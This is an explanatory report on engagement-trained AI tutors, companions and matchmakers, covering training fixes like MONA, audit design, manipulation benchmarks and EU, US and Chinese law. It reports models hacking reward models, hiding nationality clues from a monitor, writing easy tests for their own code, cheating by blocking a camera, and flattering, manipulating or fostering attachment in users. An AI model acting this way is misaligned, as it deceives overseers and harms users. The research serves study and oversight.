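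*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, describes a five-month high-school trial in which a system trained by reinforcement learning chose each student's practice problems. Its students did better on a final exam without AI than students who worked through a fixed sequence. The system learned from students' responses during practice, not from their exam scores. According to the review, frequent rewards are easy to learn from but easy to exploit, while delayed results are closer to real learning but noisy.

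The standards of a judge other than the user also need not change when the user's do. In the worked example, a judge who keeps the demanding user's standards gives steering 0.4 and serving 0.5, however easy to satisfy the user becomes. Using outside judges is therefore an easy way to approximate holding the person fixed, without modeling how that person would have developed.

But the system can learn to exploit the judge instead. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a chatbot's score from the reward model judging it kept rising during training, while its performance on a separate benchmark first improved and then fell. Penalising new exploits as they appeared kept benchmark performance high. This suggests developers need to keep updating the reward model and to check progress with a second measure that they don't train on.

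### Approval that looks ahead

An outside overseer can also account for long-term benefits that training on a short horizon ignores. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to optimize only the current step. The reward for each step is the immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

Suppose a teacher oversees the tutor in the worked example. The hard exercise earns 0.4 now, and the teacher adds 0.3 because the exercise should help the student learn. Its total of 0.7 beats the 0.5 for serving. An attempt to get the student used to praise also earns 0.4 now, but the teacher adds nothing. Ordinary training can't distinguish these two actions, because they earn the same reward now and have the same effect on later reward, so only the teacher's addition separates them.

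This works only if the overseer judges whether the plan makes sense, rather than calculating approval from the reward the plan later brings. At a discount factor of 0.9, that calculation would add 0.72 to both actions and restore the incentive to steer.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar failure in a loan application experiment. A language model first summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan. In the data, nationality helped predict the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues to nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor didn't notice them. With the new method, the model didn't learn to do this. But when the researchers based approval of the summaries on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from them, the hidden clues returned.

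In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With the new method, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. A tutor that sets its own quizzes could similarly make them easy.

Someone still has to supply the approval, and replacing an ideal overseer with a learned one may be hard. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a simple grid game where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In results released with the original MONA work, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none with ideal approval. With the best learned overseer Heath tried, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval. Heath's training runs were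 very short, so the agent may not have learned enough.

The method doesn't stop flattery that is rewarded immediately, and a system can still benefit from impressing whoever gives the approval. It therefore offers little protection when a companion's user is also its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to deal with flattery through better oversight, and they warn that hindsight feedback can encourage multi-step plans. Hindsight feedback still seems more useful than their method for current chatbots, because the best-documented problems, such as GPT-4o's flattery, appear within single replies. They don't recommend their method for today's systems, partly because it can reduce performance.

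### Choosing a method for games, tutors and companions

Researchers have tried few of these methods on real people. Liang and colleagues had shoppers use a chatbot trained with simulated hindsight, and CK-12 gave students a hint system whose reward included performance over a whole session. Carroll and colleagues tested their penalty only on simulated users, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt did the same with path-specific objectives. The experiments on forward-looking approval didn't involve users at all.

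Matchmaking and difficulty systems look like the easiest place to try penalties or path-specific objectives. They have few possible actions and plenty of records, and skill matching or randomly chosen boards would be a natural baseline. For example, a company could hold a player's willingness to spend fixed while still rewarding the system for matches that players enjoy. A short horizon wouldn't be enough, since the 2017 matchmaking method from Electronic Arts looks only one match ahead and still favours mismatches. For game masters, ratings from new players would help, because regular players may have come to expect less.

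AI tutors are best trained on students' results in delayed tests, with teachers' approval guiding the many small choices the tutors make between tests. Using a short horizon alone, or penalizing all changes in the student, would discourage teaching.

Companions are the hardest case. Hindsight ratings suit the practical advice they give, but not the companionship. For companionship, a developer could train on one reply at a time, use judges who aren't users, and stop choosing versions by how well they retain users, but the companion would then learn less about what each user enjoys. Penalizing growing attachment would be more direct, but the developer would first need to predict how attached each person would have become with a different companion.

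## Audits, user controls and law

A company that adopts one of these training methods still has to check whether it worked, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe the company. Engagement figures can't show whether the method worked, because engagement also rises when the AI makes people easier to satisfy.

### What an auditor needs to measure

An auditor first needs a comparison group that the system hasn't adapted to. The company can pick new users at random and give them a fixed version for several months. People who switch personalization off themselves are a poor substitute, since they probably differ from other users in other ways. If both groups still get a chatbot trained on everyone's engagement, the comparison will miss the effect of that training, even with the individual user model turned off for one group.

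Matchmaking needs a different split because players affect each other. A player in the comparison group might keep meeting opponents whom the engagement-based system chose. An auditor could assign whole regions to one system or the other, but that leaves few regions to compare.

Someone who does not work on the product should then collect the outcomes. These could be exam results for a tutor, or, for a companion, a survey about sleep, loneliness and time with friends that includes people who have stopped using the app. At the end, people who used the adapted version and people who did not could all use the same version for a week. If the first group rates the same replies higher, the system has probably changed them, and the exam or survey results help show whether the change was good.

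The auditor also needs records of what the company optimized, including both the reward used in training and the figures managers used to choose which version to release. Otherwise, a company could truthfully say that it trains on one reply at a time without disclosing that it chooses versions by their 30-day user retention.

### An example audit with a harm to 2% of users

Suppose an auditor studies 40,000 new adult users of a companion app. A random half get a version trained to increase retention, and the rest get the same model without that training. After three months, a survey company asks them all to rate their wellbeing from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. All these numbers are invented.

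The retention training raises wellbeing by 1 point for 98% of users. It lowers it by 10 points for the other 2%, who were already isolated when they joined. The average effect is:

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78

The margin of error is about 0.4, so the auditor finds a clear improvement. The app is good for people on average, and a larger sample would only make the auditor more confident of that.

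| People compared | Number in each half | Effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,000 | +0.8 | ±0.4 |
| The vulnerable 2%, if the auditor could identify them perfectly | 400 | −10 | ±2.8 |
| The same 2%, in an audit of only 2,000 people | 20 | −10 | ±12.4 |
| Everyone flagged by a questionnaire | 1,300 | −1.7 | ±1.5 |

The last row is the most realistic. Everyone fills in a questionnaire before the random split, and it flags 80% of the vulnerable users but also 5% of the others. Only 640 of the 2,600 flagged people are vulnerable, so the small benefit to the rest hides most of the harm. If half of the flagged people don't answer the final survey, the margin of error grows to about 2.2 and the audit misses the harm.

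The auditor could look for a better flag in the system's behaviour. In the earlier experiment where only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to treat those users differently. The auditor could run both versions of the companion on each person's opening messages and flag the people for whom the replies differ most. As long as people sent those messages before they were split between the versions, the flag doesn't depend on which version they went on to use, and the comparison stays fair.

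The auditor should choose the groups in advance. Someone who checks 40 groups after the fact will find about two "significant" differences by chance, so a company could dismiss a real difference as chance too. The auditor should also get participants' consent and stop early if the flagged users get much worse.

### Tests for manipulative replies

Testing a chatbot's replies takes much less work than following its users for months. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts written to elicit *dark patterns*, which are designs that influence people's behaviour against their intentions. The prompts cover six categories, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products, and "user retention", meaning here an attempt to create a sense of friendship. Three language models judged the replies.

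Across 14 models, 48% of replies contained a dark pattern, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Retention was among the most common categories at 77%, and sycophancy was the least common at 13%.

The retention figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the prompts encourage friendly replies. In one example, a user calls the chatbot friendly and asks whether it could talk every day, and a reply that it would be delighted counts as a dark pattern. Such a reply is little indication of whether the chatbot would try to stop someone from leaving.

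*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models. The average rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English, but the rates for retention were still 72.4% and 75.2%. The categories and models also changed, so the lower average doesn't show that chatbots have improved. Liu and colleagues also left out replies in which a model refused on safety grounds. This makes the rates look higher, because refusing is often the right response to these prompts.

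Both tests score the reply to a single message, and neither covers the whole product. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. A companion app may also add a character, a memory of past conversations and its own training.

Newer tests use longer conversations. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios and scored them on 15 manipulation strategies, with a maximum total of 150. Four models averaged above 30: DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In a public ranking, these four and GPT-5.4 were the five most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 scored much lower, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative. The simulated user gave in more often when manipulation scores were higher, but this is weak evidence about people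 because GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations.

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots go along with a user who is becoming attached to them. Their simulated users included a widowed retiree and a computer science student. Each began with an ordinary request, then increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it or relied on it for decisions. The researchers collected 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models and scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

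Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model. When the simulated user escalated in all three ways at once, all eight models except the two Claude models encouraged attachment significantly more than in ordinary conversations.

These results came from one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the users. A second judge, GPT-5.2, found a significant increase in only four models. In a separate set of 24 comparisons, the two judges reached different conclusions on ten. Much of the disagreement came from how they used the scale, since Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52% of replies and GPT-5.2 to only 9%. The judges still ranked the eight models almost identically. A regulator could therefore use this kind of test to compare products, but would struggle to defend a fixed pass mark.

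*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured changes in people's beliefs and in what they were willing to do, including with money. In nine experiments, 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards about public policy, finance or health. The model had a hidden goal, and in one condition it was also told to use manipulative tactics.

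The model could change both, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded, and results differed between topics and countries. A chatbot with a low benchmark score could therefore still have a lot of influence. The experiments also used a fixed model in short conversations, so they can't replace an audit of a companion that retrains on its users for months.

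### What users can control

Users can try to train the system themselves by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025, NeurIPS) shows when this works on a system that maximizes engagement.

In the model, people decide deliberately whether to engage with something, but impulse determines how long they continue. For example, someone at work wants calm music, but songs by a favourite singer hold their attention longer. If most other users are happy with the singer, the system recommends the singer's songs first. The user can signal what they want by refusing to listen, but they miss out on some enjoyment until the system changes its recommendations.

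Suppose calm music is worth b to the user and the singer's songs are worth a smaller amount, a. Refusing is worthwhile only if the user's horizon, counted in recommendations, is longer than:

b / (b − a)

If calm music is worth 1 and the singer 0.8, the user will skip the singer only if they think more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 0.95, they have to think more than 20 ahead. People who don't think that far ahead listen to the singer, and the system gains nothing by offering anything else.

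A small button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. With a cost of c per press, the threshold becomes:

(b − ka + c) / (b − a)

Here k is how long the calm music holds the user, divided by how long the singer does. If k is 0.5 and c is 0.05, one threshold falls from 5 to 3.25 and the other from 20 to 11.5. The button helps because users can make their preference clear without giving up the tempting songs entirely.

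Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that their interests stay fixed during a session. Someone who is growing attached to a companion may not want to press the button by the time it would help. A company could offer controls that don't require repeated effort, such as a daily limit the user sets in advance or a way to erase the user model. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling.

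Another option is software that watches the conversation on the user's behalf. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test of such an agent, in which a chatbot makes ten manipulative suggestions and people decide each time whether to follow them. Warnings might be most useful for tactics people don't notice. De Freitas says in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at detecting manipulation when a companion promises one more thing before the user leaves.

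### What companies promise

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that it uses to train Claude. In it, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

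OpenAI made a similar commitment in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said it cares more about whether people have done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, but that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are also a measure of engagement, so a company that stops rewarding time spent can still select for retention.

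Outsiders have tested some of the resulting behaviour. Claude models had the lowest rates of dark patterns in DarkBench and the lowest scores in CoMPASS, which fits Anthropic's stated aims. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, on how chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini use emotion to keep people paying, sharing data and chatting. None of these tests can show which metric a company used to choose its latest release. An auditor would need the company's internal records to determine that.

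### European law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so it could apply to behaviour that training produced but nobody planned. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

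The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that delays a user by 80 seconds with a plea would almost certainly fall below that threshold. Months of worsening isolation might meet it, but a regulator would need something like the audit above to prove that the companion caused the isolation.

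The act also has stricter rules for *high-risk* systems. In education, these include systems that evaluate what students have learned, even when the results only steer what they study next. This covers many adaptive tutors in schools, though probably not a language app that someone uses at home. Providers must manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs ("feedback loops" in the act's wording). These rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

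The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, could cover some harms that fall short of "significant harm". The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization. The law is aimed mainly at design and could eventually apply to games as well as companions.

### American state laws

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and against features that maximize engagement, such as points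 or rewards. Connecticut goes further and forbids offering minors a companion if certain kinds of harmful interaction are reasonably foreseeable.

Disclosure is the easiest of these duties to check, but probably the least useful against steering. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing doesn't change how they respond emotionally.

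California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. When a company knew that a user was a minor, it had to say that the chatbot was an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. In September, California passed a much more detailed law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Companies must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, but it keeps an exception for certain video game characters.

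The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
- asking for purchases that it presents as necessary to keep the relationship going

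The last item is what *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls a relationship-based deceptive pattern, one that exploits people's impulse to look after a relationship. By default, the law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off notifications and the memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Without memory, the chatbot has a much less detailed user model, which should make it harder to tailor its tactics to one child.

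Before releasing a new companion, a company must assess the risks to children and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. This requirement is sensible because the results in CoMPASS depended so much on the judge. But the law counts psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A company could argue that this excludes harm to the few unusually vulnerable children, whom a system trained on engagement might learn to target.

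Independent auditors must check whether companies comply with the law. An earlier version of the bill would have sent every audit report to the state's attorney general, who would have published an annual summary, according to the bill's history on CalMatters. Under the final law, the attorney general can obtain a report only "for cause", and it stays confidential. Legislators also dropped punitive damages, but children who suffer actual harm can still sue.

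Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. The old protections for minors seem to end on January 1, which would leave a six-month gap.

McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

### The federal inquiry and China's rules

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion products work. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they use what people tell the chatbot, and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry imposes no new duties, but the FTC can use it to obtain internal records that aren't available through benchmarks.

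China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft prohibits companies from designing these systems to addict users, control them psychologically or replace social contact. It requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use, forbids companions from obstructing users who want to leave, and generally requires separate consent before companies train on users' conversations.

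| Law or inquiry | Disclosure | Design | Training signal | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | No | Yes | Only if it leads to a banned practice | Yes, if harm is significant |
| EU high-risk rules for education | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the rule on feedback loops | Partly, through monitoring |
| California's SB 243 | Yes | A little | No | Only through lawsuits |
| Adam's Law | Yes | Yes, for children | Possibly, through limits on using children's data | Through risk assessments and lawsuits |
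| Other state laws | Yes | Mostly for minors | Not directly | Little |
| US federal inquiry | Asks about it | Asks about it | Asks about it | Asks about it |
| China's 2025 draft | Yes | Yes | Yes, through consent and banned goals | Partly, through checks for dependence |

Few of these rules apply directly to the training reward. A company could comply with a ban on flattery by filtering out flattering replies while still rewarding the chatbot for retaining users. The chatbot might then learn another tactic, as one did in the simulated booking experiment. Requiring companies to show auditors their rewards and release criteria would be a modest addition to the audits California already requires.

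These laws mostly don't cover matchmaking and difficulty systems. The EU's ban could still apply to a matchmaker that exploited vulnerable players to get them to spend money, if the losses were large enough.

### Enforcement so far

Much of the enforcement against companion apps has relied on older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika €5 million for processing people's data without a proper legal basis and failing to verify users' ages. The case did not address whether the companion manipulated anyone.

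A mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle.

Attorneys general also intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the number of US accounts in the planned sale at more than 21 million. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the auction and that the data of users under 18 would not be transferred. If the court approves the sale, adults' data will go to the buyer.

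### Free expression, cost and paternalism

Companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, or that users have a right to receive them. In the Florida case, the judge declined to decide at that early stage that the replies were speech. The objection is strongest against rules about content. A court might reasonably ask how a company should tell when praise for a child's poem is disproportionate, and a novelist's companion may need to beg someone not to leave because the scene calls for it. A rule about what a company rewards in training is easier to defend because the chatbot could still plead in a story. The rule would only stop the company from rewarding the chatbot for every extra minute the user stays.

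Cost is a more practical problem. According to a California Assembly analysis of AB 2023, a companion bill to Adam's Law, a group representing startups argued that the bill would cost startups disproportionately, while a children's advocacy institute said it didn't go far enough. The startups have a point. If each of the 2,600 interviews in the example audit cost $30, the total would be $78,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be a serious expense for a company with five employees. A small company might also not have 40,000 new users to study. Adam's Law helps a little by letting companies use one risk assessment for several similar chatbots, or reuse one prepared for another law. Legislators could also require long-term audits only above a certain number of users.

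The paternalism objection is that adults are entitled to spend their evenings with a companion, just as they are with television. Most of the state protections apply only to minors, which avoids much of the problem, though a two-hour limit also affects a lonely 17-year-old who benefits from the conversations. For adults, a law could leave the choice of companion to the user and still require an easy exit, user-set limits and a plain statement of what the company optimizes. These rules would help people carry out their own decisions, but they wouldn't protect someone who has come to want the companion more while enjoying it less. Protecting that person would require the government to overrule what they now say they want.
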